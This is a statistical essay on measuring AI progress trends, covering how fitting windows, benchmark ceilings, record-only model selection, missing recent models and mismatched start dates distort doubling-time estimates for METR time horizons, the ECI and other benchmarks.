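Doubling-time estimates for single years vary so much that progress can appear to have sped up or slowed down, depending on which estimates are compared. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 104 days in the first version of their paper and 143 days in the revised version. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August, which implies that progress sped up. Comparing the same 2025 figure with the 104-day estimate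 for 2024 would suggest that it slowed down. With so few models a year, the result depends heavily on which ones an analyst puts at each end of the period.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. That lies between the enlarged suite's results for windows starting in 2023 and 2024. The tasks have changed again since those results, so the number alone doesn't show whether growth has slowed or sped up.

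### The long window and the recent one

Kwa and colleagues chose the long window because shorter ones gave inconsistent results. In their exploratory data, the doubling time was about six months for models since 2023 and about three months for those from 2024 alone, and they concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust. Extending the series back to 2019 also let them compare the recent trend with the longer one. A line fitted only to models since 2023, on the longer tasks, had a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because the shorter fit has wide error bars.

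A long window also averages over jumps and plateaus, which is an advantage if more are coming. Extrapolating the end-to-end ECI slope from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in effect assumes another 4.7-point jump every two years. Starting from GPT-4 implies one about every three years, and starting from o1-mini implies none. The data since 2023 contain only one such jump, so no method of fitting them can settle which assumption is right. Choosing a window is therefore partly a judgement about whether developers will again find something comparable to reasoning models.

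The main argument for fitting only recent models is that a long window responds too slowly when the pace really has changed. Suppose METR's trend became steeper at the start of 2024 and its models were released at even intervals from early 2019. By November 2025, the new pace would have had only 19% of the weight in the fitted slope, and by the end of 2026 still only about a third. A 2027 forecast based on that slope would mostly reflect how fast AI improved before 2024. Kwa and colleagues saw an early sign of this problem in the revised paper, where o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

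The very short tasks that extend METR's series back to 2019 also differ from the longer ones in how models were tested, because the models answered a simple prompt rather than working as agents. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two sets of tasks, so the sets may not be on quite the same difficulty scale. If they aren't, the slope since 2019 partly reflects the mismatch between them.

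Later results offer a rough test of the different windows. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, a year of growth at the enlarged suite's doubling times predicts the following horizons for November 2026:

| Window used for the forecast | Doubling time (days) | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 90 hours |

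Faisal reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, the trend from the window starting in 2023 came closest to predicting it. The seven-month trend was too slow by a factor of two, and the steepest trend was too fast by about the same factor.

This favours the middle window only slightly. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, and even the 2019 trend would reach 43 hours if it started from the top of that range. The November 2026 figure also comes from a different set of tasks. The test does count against using the 2024 slope without adjustment. To end up at 40 hours, that slope would need a starting horizon of less than two and a half hours, which is below METR's interval.

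## What do ceilings, record-only plots and the newest model do to the end of a trend?

The newest models in a series affect the slope as much as the oldest do, but their scores are usually less reliable. The best of them are often close to the limit of what the benchmark can measure, and evaluators may not have tested all of their competitors yet.

### Raw scores flatten near the ceiling

In the earlier example, log-odds rose at a constant rate, but the percentage score rose 46 points in the second year and 22 in the third, so progress appeared to slow by about half.

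MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, went through the same cycle. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores rose about 15 points a year up to GPT-4 and less than 2 points a year after it. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

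Converting the scores to log-odds is of limited help, because the result depends heavily on where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 93.5% and an allowance for guessing, log-odds rose by 0.8 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If more of the questions were faulty and the ceiling was 91%, the rise would be 1.8. The same change in the ceiling alters the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by only about 12%. Near the top of the scale, conversion therefore replaces a slope that is too low with one that is very uncertain.

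### Time horizons become unstable instead

METR's time horizon has no maximum value, but estimating where a model's success rate crosses 50% requires long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it solves. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, few failures remain to locate that point. In some rounds of METR's bootstrap, the resampled tasks include few of these failures, and the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. This stretches the upper end of the confidence interval more than the lower end.

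| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Enlarged | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6 |

Adding longer tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise, but within weeks the estimate for Anthropic's next model was imprecise again. The upper limits for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, 66 and 55 hours, are well beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours. These limits depend on the assumed shape of the curve, so the narrower interval for Mythos Preview doesn't mean that METR measured it better. As of early September 2026, METR's changelog listed no revision to either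 result since METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May.

The next table shows how this affects a slope. It takes the four 2025 models from the first worked example and adds Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Horizon used for Claude Opus 4.6 | Slope (doublings per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Model left out | 3.0 | 4.0 months |
| 5 hours | 2.4 | 5.0 months |
| 12 hours | 3.4 | 3.6 months |
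| 66 hours | 5.3 | 2.3 months |

The trend either slowed down or nearly doubled in speed, depending on where the newest model's true horizon lies within its interval. (The other four horizons predate METR's correction of March 2026, but this hardly affects the comparison.) METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

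METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed a measured horizon of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Across that range, the doubling time in the five-model series would be between 3.1 and 4.1 months.

Longer tasks would fix the problem for a while, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing a 160-hour task once would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer willing to spend a month on it. A reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat* estimates that METR's existing, incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years. It adds that most tasks of 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained, so longer tasks may also be less valid as tests. METR's November 2026 update included much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still wrote in its title that capabilities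 are "getting harder to measure".

### Modelling choices that move only the newest models

A small statistical mistake can tilt a trend, as METR's correction of March 2026 shows. Before the correction, when METR's software estimated a model's horizon h and steepness β, it subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit. This technique, called regularisation, is meant to prevent extreme estimates. The penalty pushed the estimates of β down, so every curve came out a little too shallow.

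How a flatter curve changes a model's horizon depends on where the model's data lie. Suppose a strong model succeeds 73% of the time on four-hour tasks, which is a log-odds of 1. If log-odds fall by 0.7 with each doubling of task length, the model's 50% horizon is 10.8 hours. If they fall by only 0.6, it is 12.7 hours. For a weak model that succeeds 27% of the time on four-minute tasks, the 50% point lies at shorter tasks, so the same flattening lowers its horizon from 89 seconds to 76. A model in the middle of the range has data on both sides of its 50% point, so its horizon barely moves.

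Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. The largest reduction METR reported for recent models was 20%, or 0.32 doublings. If the error had grown steadily from zero to that size over one year, it would have added 0.32 doublings a year to the slope, making a four-month doubling time look like 3.6 months. Over six years, it would have added only 0.05 doublings a year. An error in the newest scores is therefore a minor problem for METR's trend since 2019 but a serious one for claims about the past year.

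METR also tried changing other parts of the calculation, mostly with the same result. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. The reduction was substantial only for Opus 4.6, because it was the closest to the end of the task suite.

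Giving every model the same steepness avoids much of this distortion. In METR's tests, this version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. It puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Using that figure as the fifth point and leaving the others unchanged lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.1, and the apparent acceleration disappears.

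Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the newest horizons. Some tasks are listed among the longest only because someone overestimated them, so the longest listed lengths are too high on average. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the lengths, observing how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no error. This correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by roughly 25 to 40% on the standard curve. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out an effect of zero. A simpler check, capping all lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%. Barry, who wrote METR's note, was surprised that critics hadn't focused more on tasks whose lengths are only estimated, since these will become more common as tasks get longer.

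These reductions overlap, so they should not be multiplied together. After the adjustment for errors in length, the standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7.6 hours and the shared-steepness curve gives 7.9. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47%, but this applies to old and new models alike, so it hardly affects the doubling time. On balance, METR's standard figures for early 2026 are more likely to overstate the recent slope than to understate it, at least for the kind of task in its suite.

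### The bias from keeping only record-setting models

Many trend lines include only record-setting models, because forecasts usually concern the best system available. A line through all models would also depend on how many small, cheap ones developers released. Several models like Claude 3 Haiku, for example, would lower the line even if the best models hadn't changed.

The drawback is that a model can set a record through luck as well as ability. Suppose several models are equally capable and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score will then tend to be above the true capability by an amount that grows with the number of models:

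| Equally able models | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations of the error | Excess in ECI points if one standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |

Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies an error of about two points. If the number of comparable releases each quarter stayed the same, the excess would too, raising the line without making it steeper. But if the number rose from one to ten over two years, the best scores would gain 3.1 points, or about 1.5 points a year, with no improvement in the models. That is about a tenth of the recent ECI slope of 14 points a year and a quarter of the older slope of 6.

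A short series has this bias even when the pace of releases is constant, because its first model sets the record whatever it scores. If five equally able models come out during a year, the record after the fifth is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the first score. On the ECI, that would look like 2.3 points of progress in a year.

Both calculations are close to the worst case, partly because models take the same tasks, and an error that raises all their scores equally doesn't change which one comes first. Luck also matters less when each generation is much better than the last, since a new model will usually set a record even with a somewhat unlucky score. It matters most when several developers have similarly capable models, or when the benchmark is nearly saturated and the errors are large. The latest record is especially suspect then, because no later results have yet confirmed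 that level of capability.

Analysts can reduce the bias by choosing models without using their scores, for example by taking each developer's most expensive general-purpose model. The line then still describes systems near the frontier, but the data include flagship models that scored low by chance as well as those that scored high by chance.

### Models missing from the recent end

A chart may also lack the models that would most affect the latest part of its trend. METR published a horizon for o3 on the day OpenAI released it, but took 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 weeks for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Part of the delay arises because METR runs each task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs, and staff then check for cheating and for runs that stopped because the model's budget was too small. An analyst who downloads the data soon after several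 releases will get whichever of the new models have finished this process.

Missing models don't bias the trend's slope if they are typical of their time and the pace is constant, but their absence hides a recent change of pace. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026. The next major update came in November. At a doubling time of four months, horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.8 in those six months.

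Some analysts filled the gap by converting index scores into horizons. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Such estimates may be reasonable for a single model, but they add no independent evidence about the trend. If the index rises steadily, the conversion makes horizons double at a steady rate, whether or not models are managing longer tasks.

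Naam compared converted horizons with OpenAI's data on its internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as the internal tasks that models completed, and it also grew much faster between June and October 2026. OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's and its staff know their own projects well, which would explain at least part of the difference in length. The difference in growth is more relevant to the slope, but it is based on only a few months of data.

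Public benchmark histories also omit unreleased models, which are likely to be better than the public models of the same date. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that progress on Anthropic's own index had recently accelerated to 1.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic had previously estimated 1.7, and METR attributed its higher figure to including models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

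Unreleased models are hard to place on a trend line because they have no release date. Suppose the frontier gains 28 points over two years, or 14 points a year. If the analyst plots the first model at its public release date but the last at the date its developer finished it, three months before release, the gain appears to take 1.75 years and the slope rises to 16 points a year. Using completion dates for every model would avoid this, but developers seldom publish them.

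### Handling the last few points

The simplest precaution is to fit the line with and without the newest model. For the five-model METR series, leaving out Opus 4.6 changes the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.0. With five quarterly models, however, dropping the newest shortens the window from twelve months to nine and makes the standard error of the slope about 40% larger. The analyst should decide whether to drop the newest model before seeing its score, since dropping it only when it looks too high would bias the slope downwards.

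When a benchmark is close to saturation, it is better to end the window on the date when the best models reach the unreliable range. The cut-off has to apply to dates, not individual scores. If an analyst removed every METR result above 16 hours but kept weaker models released later, the remaining points would level off just below 16 hours, and progress would seem to have stopped.

A third option is to treat the score as a lower bound, which suits a result such as "at least 16 hours". Instead of asking how far the model's score is from the line, the fit uses the probability that the true value exceeds the bound:

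P = 1 − Φ((L − a − bx) / σ)

Here L is the bound, a + bx is the line's value on the model's release date, σ is the typical scatter around the line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line is already well above the bound, P is close to 1 and the model hardly affects the slope. If the line is below the bound, the model raises the line.

The line through the four models from 2025 reaches 16 hours in mid-May 2026, shortly after METR published its result for Mythos Preview. A lower bound of 16 hours would therefore make the slope slightly steeper. But METR's interval for the model begins at 8.5 hours, which the line had already passed in January. With that more cautious bound, Mythos Preview is consistent with the 2025 trend and provides almost no evidence about whether progress has since sped up.

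The 80% horizon stays within the range of task lengths for longer than the 50% horizon does. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, and METR has many more tasks below that length than above 16 hours. But the 80% horizon isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, through the formula h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR points out that better results on very long tasks can lower it by making the curve shallower. Other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. If all models share one steepness, as in the version that predicts best, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time.

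## How can benchmarks with different starting dates be compared over the same period?

In an earlier example, two benchmarks tracked the same progress perfectly but gave slopes of 1.16 and 1.84, because one history began in January 2022 and the other in September 2024. If an analyst refits the longer history from September 2024, its slope is also 1.84. Using a common window, a span of dates that every series covers, removes differences in slope that come only from the dates. It also makes the estimates less precise because the analyst has to discard data, in this case more than two and a half years of scores.

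### Building the comparison

The scores first need a shared unit, which can be doublings of the time horizon if the task lengths are known. Some scales only look comparable. For example, Epoch AI built an index from several mathematics benchmarks and rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the ECI. Both indices therefore gain 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, however fast AI was improving at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a similar limitation, since its method scales the mathematics and software indices to the same level as the general one. Such indices can't show which subject is improving faster, but they can show whether the pace within a subject has changed, because the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one doesn't depend on the units.

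The common period starts once all the benchmarks are usable and ends when any of them saturates. If one benchmark gives usable scores from March 2023 to June 2025 and another from September 2024 to June 2026, they share only nine months.

Within those dates, the analyst keeps the models that have scores on every benchmark, ideally from tests with similar settings. Otherwise a gap like the missing early-2024 models in one of METR's AIME series could change one benchmark's slope but not the other's. Comparing benchmarks in pairs keeps many more models than requiring scores on all of them. For example, if each benchmark has scores for 80% of models and the gaps are unrelated, two benchmarks share 64% of the models and five share only 33%. Keeping only record-setting models also creates a mismatch, because different models set the records on different benchmarks. One of Epoch AI's alternatives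 avoids this by using the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regardless of their scores.

The analyst then refits the slopes and repeats the comparison for other start and end dates. Hydrologists do this because river gauges, like benchmarks, have different starting dates. Hannaford, Buys and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of decadal-scale variability on trends in long European streamflow records*, fitted trends to every combination of start and end year between 1932 and 2004. Earlier studies had found falling river flows since 1960 in southern and eastern Europe. In parts of eastern Europe, the decline also appeared in periods starting in the 1930s. In southern France, the longer records showed flows rising until the 1960s, so the decline there depended on the starting date.

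A grid for the ECI shows how much the measured AI trend depends on the start and end dates. Each cell gives the slope, in points per year, of a straight line from the model on the left to the model at the top.

| Window starts with | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 10.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 20.8 | 17.7 | 16.5 |
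| o1-mini (September 2024) | 17.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 13.4 | 11.5 | 13.4 |

Suppose another index on the same scale runs only from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 and rises 15 points a year. That is a third faster than the ECI's rise over its full history (11.2 points a year) but more than a quarter slower than its rise over the same ten months (20.8).

To compare two long series, the analyst makes a grid of growth rates over different periods for each and subtracts one grid from the other. If progress is faster on the same benchmark in nearly every cell, the result depends little on the choice of dates. If the sign of the difference changes with the starting date, the analyst should report which benchmark had faster progress in which periods. Neighbouring cells use mostly the same scores, so agreement among twelve cells is much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent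 results.

### Regressing the difference

A model that is unusually good for its release date will tend to be above the trend on both benchmarks. Let u be the amount by which it beats the usual level for its date, x its release date, and e the error specific to one benchmark. Its scores on benchmarks A and B are then

y_A = a_A + b_A x + u + e_A

y_B = a_B + b_B x + u + e_B

Subtracting the second from the first gives

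y_A − y_B = (a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B)x + (e_A − e_B)

The u term cancels, and the slope of the difference against release date is the gap between the two rates of progress. If both series contain exactly the same models, fitting two lines and subtracting their slopes gives the same estimate, but the standard error calculated from the differences is smaller when the deviations from the two lines are positively correlated. If the scatter around each line has standard deviation σ and the two sets of deviations have correlation ρ, the difference has a scatter of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), compared with σ√2 for uncorrelated deviations. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the standard error, which would otherwise take about four times as many models.

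METR's original and enlarged task suites make a convenient example, because METR tested some models on both.

| Model | Release | Original suite (minutes) | Enlarged suite (minutes) | Difference in log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.4 | 3.6 | −1.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 214 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 0.15 |

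For these four models, the slope is 2.16 doublings a year on the original suite (standard error 0.19) and 2.67 on the enlarged one (standard error 0.38). If the errors in the two slopes were unrelated, the gap of 0.51 would have a standard error of 0.43. Regressing the last column on release date gives the same gap with a standard error of 0.25. This standard error is smaller mainly because the March version of GPT-4 is above both lines and the November version is below both.

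With only four models, the estimated gap is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.6. METR's fits since 2023, which use more models, imply a gap of about 0.6. The two suites also share many tasks, so errors should cancel more between them than between benchmarks from different subjects. For example, the advantage that Claude models tend to have in software would remain in the difference between a software benchmark and a mathematics one. Errors also cancel only partly if a generally better model gains more on one benchmark than on the other.

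METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 on both suites, but this match is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. METR carried over the horizons of its earliest models from the original suite, so both series have the same first points, and those points strongly affect the slope.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Two trends can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common check for overlap can miss a difference. Lanzante gives an example in *A Cautionary Note on the Use of Error Bars*. Two estimates, 3 and 0, each have a standard error of 1, so their intervals, drawn at two standard errors, run from 1 to 5 and from −2 to 2 and overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, so the interval for the difference runs from 0.18 to 5.82 and excludes zero.

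Two intervals are separate only when their estimates differ by more than twice the sum of the standard errors, which is 4 here. The correct threshold is twice the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.83. When the standard errors are equal, the overlap test therefore requires a difference 41% larger than necessary. The mistake is common. In one year of the *Journal of Climate*, Lanzante found 17 articles that used error bars to compare two samples, and only two applied a proper test.

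The overlap test is even worse when the series share errors. Wigley, in *Statistical Issues Regarding Trends*, calls it "seriously flawed" and recommends fitting a trend to the difference series, using the root-sum-of-squares formula only for unrelated series. Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences*, compared atmospheric temperature records from satellites, weather balloons and computer reanalyses. The intervals for the individual trends overlapped in almost every case, but when the researchers tested the differences, roughly 30% of the comparisons for the lower atmosphere were significant.

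For the period since 2023, METR's intervals are 1.7 to 2.8 doublings a year on the original suite and 2.3 to 3.4 on the enlarged one. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the suites agree. A better test would extend METR's bootstrap by drawing the shared tasks once per round, using them for both suites, and recording the difference between the two slopes.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

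The broadest comparison of this kind is the METR study behind the earlier AIME and LiveCodeBench examples. METR published it in July 2025 to find out whether the growth in its software horizons was typical of other fields, using benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading models. Orban (2025), reposting METR's announcement, lists nine:

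- MATH and a mock AIME, for competition mathematics
- GPQA Diamond, for difficult science questions
- LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, for programming
- OSWorld, for operating a computer through its screen
- Video-MME, for questions about videos
- RLBench, for robotics
- Tesla FSD, for self-driving

The human times varied in quality. For OSWorld, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations, adjusted for the 72% success rate of the people attempting the tasks. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa solved sample problems and recorded the time taken. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used typical times from job interview preparation, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems.

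METR then fitted its usual success curve, with an extra term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. When a benchmark had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimated both the horizon and the steepness β of each model's curve. Many benchmarks had only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both, so METR set β to 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

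METR dropped a benchmark from the main analysis if task length hardly affected success. It dropped Video-MME because Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell only from 82% on videos under two minutes to 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. For self-driving, METR instead took the average distance that Tesla cars drove before a human intervened, converted it to minutes at assumed speeds, and multiplied by ln 2 to get the length of drive with a 50% chance of no intervention.

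The best models had reached time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Progress was exponential or somewhat faster in every field with a meaningful horizon, even self-driving, where the horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR's announcement gave a median doubling time of about four months and a range of 2.5 to 17 months, so its figure for the slowest series was slightly lower.

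METR measured each of these doubling times over a different period. It fitted a smooth trend to the record-setting models on each benchmark and measured how long the trend took to go from near the shortest task to near the longest, or across a shorter range if the data didn't cover the full one. This sensibly avoids extrapolating beyond the tasks, but the benchmark's difficulty then determines the dates. *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version, shows how much the periods could differ, with horizons in mathematics contests having grown about 50-fold in the previous year and Tesla's 6-fold in three years.

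Comparing driving and mathematics over the same period would be a good test of whether driving really is so much slower. The mathematics series covers the arrival of reasoning models, whereas most of the Tesla series predates them. The mock AIME's doubling time of three months is four doublings a year. Epoch AI's jump for reasoning models is worth about one doubling, and the pace afterwards was two to three times the earlier one. If the whole mathematics window benefited from both, then using the upper figure of three, the underlying earlier pace would be (4 − 1)/3, or one doubling a year. That is still above Tesla's 0.6, but the data are too rough for the difference to be convincing. Matching the dates also wouldn't settle which company to measure. METR thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR needs.

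Differences between the faster fields are less certain. Doubling times of two and six months differ by a factor of three, which is about the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for the effect of reasoning models, so different dates could explain the entire gap. The similar growth rate for computer use also depends on an assumed steepness, β, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld. If the true β were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same rise in scores would correspond to roughly twice as many doublings.

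One reader of the preliminary version noticed that fields with shorter starting horizons seemed to be growing faster. Chance errors alone can create this pattern, since a first score that is too low both lowers the starting point and steepens the slope. An analyst can avoid most of the problem by comparing each slope with the average level over a common window, because the errors in a least-squares slope and in the average are uncorrelated when the errors in the scores are independent and of equal size.

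### Comparisons from 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to comparing two trends over the same period in May 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI then re-estimated METR's software trend at the same reliability, using models from o1-preview onwards, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. Both figures exclude Claude Mythos Preview.

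The gap is about 0.3 doublings a year, and AISI's check suggests that it means little. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of the cyber doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the software figure. The two series also used somewhat different models and test settings. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (units of text that the model processes) to keep results comparable over time. Newer models benefit more from a larger token budget, so the cap probably makes cyber growth look slower than it is. On this evidence, software and cyber horizons were growing at about the same rate.

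Comparing trends from different starting years can reverse their ranking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which found that cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. METR's enlarged suite gives doubling times for software of about 6.4 months since 2019 and 2.9 months since 2024. Software improved faster from either starting year. But someone who compared the cyber figure since 2024 (5.7 months) with the well-known software figure since 2019 (6.4 months) would conclude that cyber skills were improving faster. The end dates also differ by a few months, which matters more for the shorter period since 2024.

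The software lead in that pair is about twofold, much larger than in AISI's comparison. This is partly because a window starting in early 2024 includes the jump to reasoning models, while AISI's window starts with the first reasoning model. The studies also used different tasks, and AISI used a reliability threshold of 80% instead of 50%. So two well-matched comparisons can disagree about the size of the gap between the same two fields.

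### How long should the window be?

A longer common window makes each slope more precise but excludes benchmarks that don't cover all of it. When comparing two particular benchmarks, the longest window that both cover is usually best, provided the scores are usable throughout. The choice is harder when estimating an average rate across many benchmarks.

Suppose that one year of shared dates keeps ten benchmarks, two years keep six, and three years keep three. Each benchmark gains six evenly spaced models a year, scores scatter around their trends by 0.5 doublings, and the true slopes differ across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings a year. The formula for evenly spaced models gives the standard error (SE) of each slope. With k benchmarks, the typical error of their average is

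√((0.6² + SE²) / k)

| Common window | Benchmarks | Models on each | Standard error of each slope | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 years | 6 | 12 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 3 years | 3 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The two-year window is best by a small margin. Extending it to three years makes each slope much more precise, but the average gets worse because only three benchmarks remain, too few to represent the variety of fields.

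The calculation assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent, which is unlikely when the same models are tested on all of them. If a model released near the end of the window is unusually strong, it steepens every slope, and adding benchmarks doesn't average out that error. The next table shows the typical error of the average if half of the variance in the scatter is common to all the benchmarks, and also if the true slopes differ twice as much.

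| Assumptions | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, slopes differ by 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Half the variance shared, slopes differ by 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Independent errors, slopes differ by 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Half the variance shared, slopes differ by 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Shared errors make the one-year window much worse, while greater variety among benchmarks makes it more important to cover many of them. METR's fields ranged from 0.6 to about 6 doublings a year, so even 1.2 may be too low, although noise and mismatched dates account for some of that range. Two years is a reasonable default, and one year is better only if the slopes differ a lot and the errors are close to independent.

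Trends estimated over very short windows are unreliable even when the dates match exactly. Over the four months of Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal tasks, a slope has three times the standard error it would have over a year with the same number of models and the same scatter. Santer and colleagues found a similar effect in temperature records. All their datasets covered 1979 to 1993, and over those years two standard ways of fitting a line could give trends that differed by more than 0.1°C per decade. The differences were generally less than half as large over 1959 to 1996, which only four datasets covered.

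The benchmarks with data for the whole of a long period are also unlikely to be typical. In the European river data, 441 gauges covered 1962 to 2004, but only 132 covered 1932 to 2004, and most of those were in Scandinavia and central Europe. *Climate-driven trends in mean and high flows* (Murphy, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) describes the same trade-off between record length and geographic coverage in Ireland.

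This selection bias is worse for AI benchmarks because fast progress ends a benchmark's history. METR assumes that LiveCodeBench tasks take from 4 to 80 minutes, a range of 4.3 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, models would cross that range in 17 months, so LiveCodeBench's history would be too short for a two-year window. If every benchmark had a range of six doublings, none that lasted three years could show an average pace above two doublings a year. An average over those benchmarks would therefore be too low. METR's own suite avoids this problem because its tasks range from about a second to many hours. Analysts can reduce the bias by reporting the one-year average alongside the longer one, or by joining series together instead of trimming them.

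### Problems that matching dates doesn't solve

Benchmarks compared over the same dates may still cover different subjects. This matters most when an analyst compares the average from one common window with the average from a later one, since the set of benchmarks will have changed in between. Suppose that horizons double twice a year on knowledge tests and four times a year on coding tests, and neither rate changes. If coding makes up a quarter of the benchmarks in the first window and three quarters in the second, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5 doublings a year, and progress appears to have sped up by 40%. The analyst can check for this by keeping each subject's share fixed or reporting the subjects separately.

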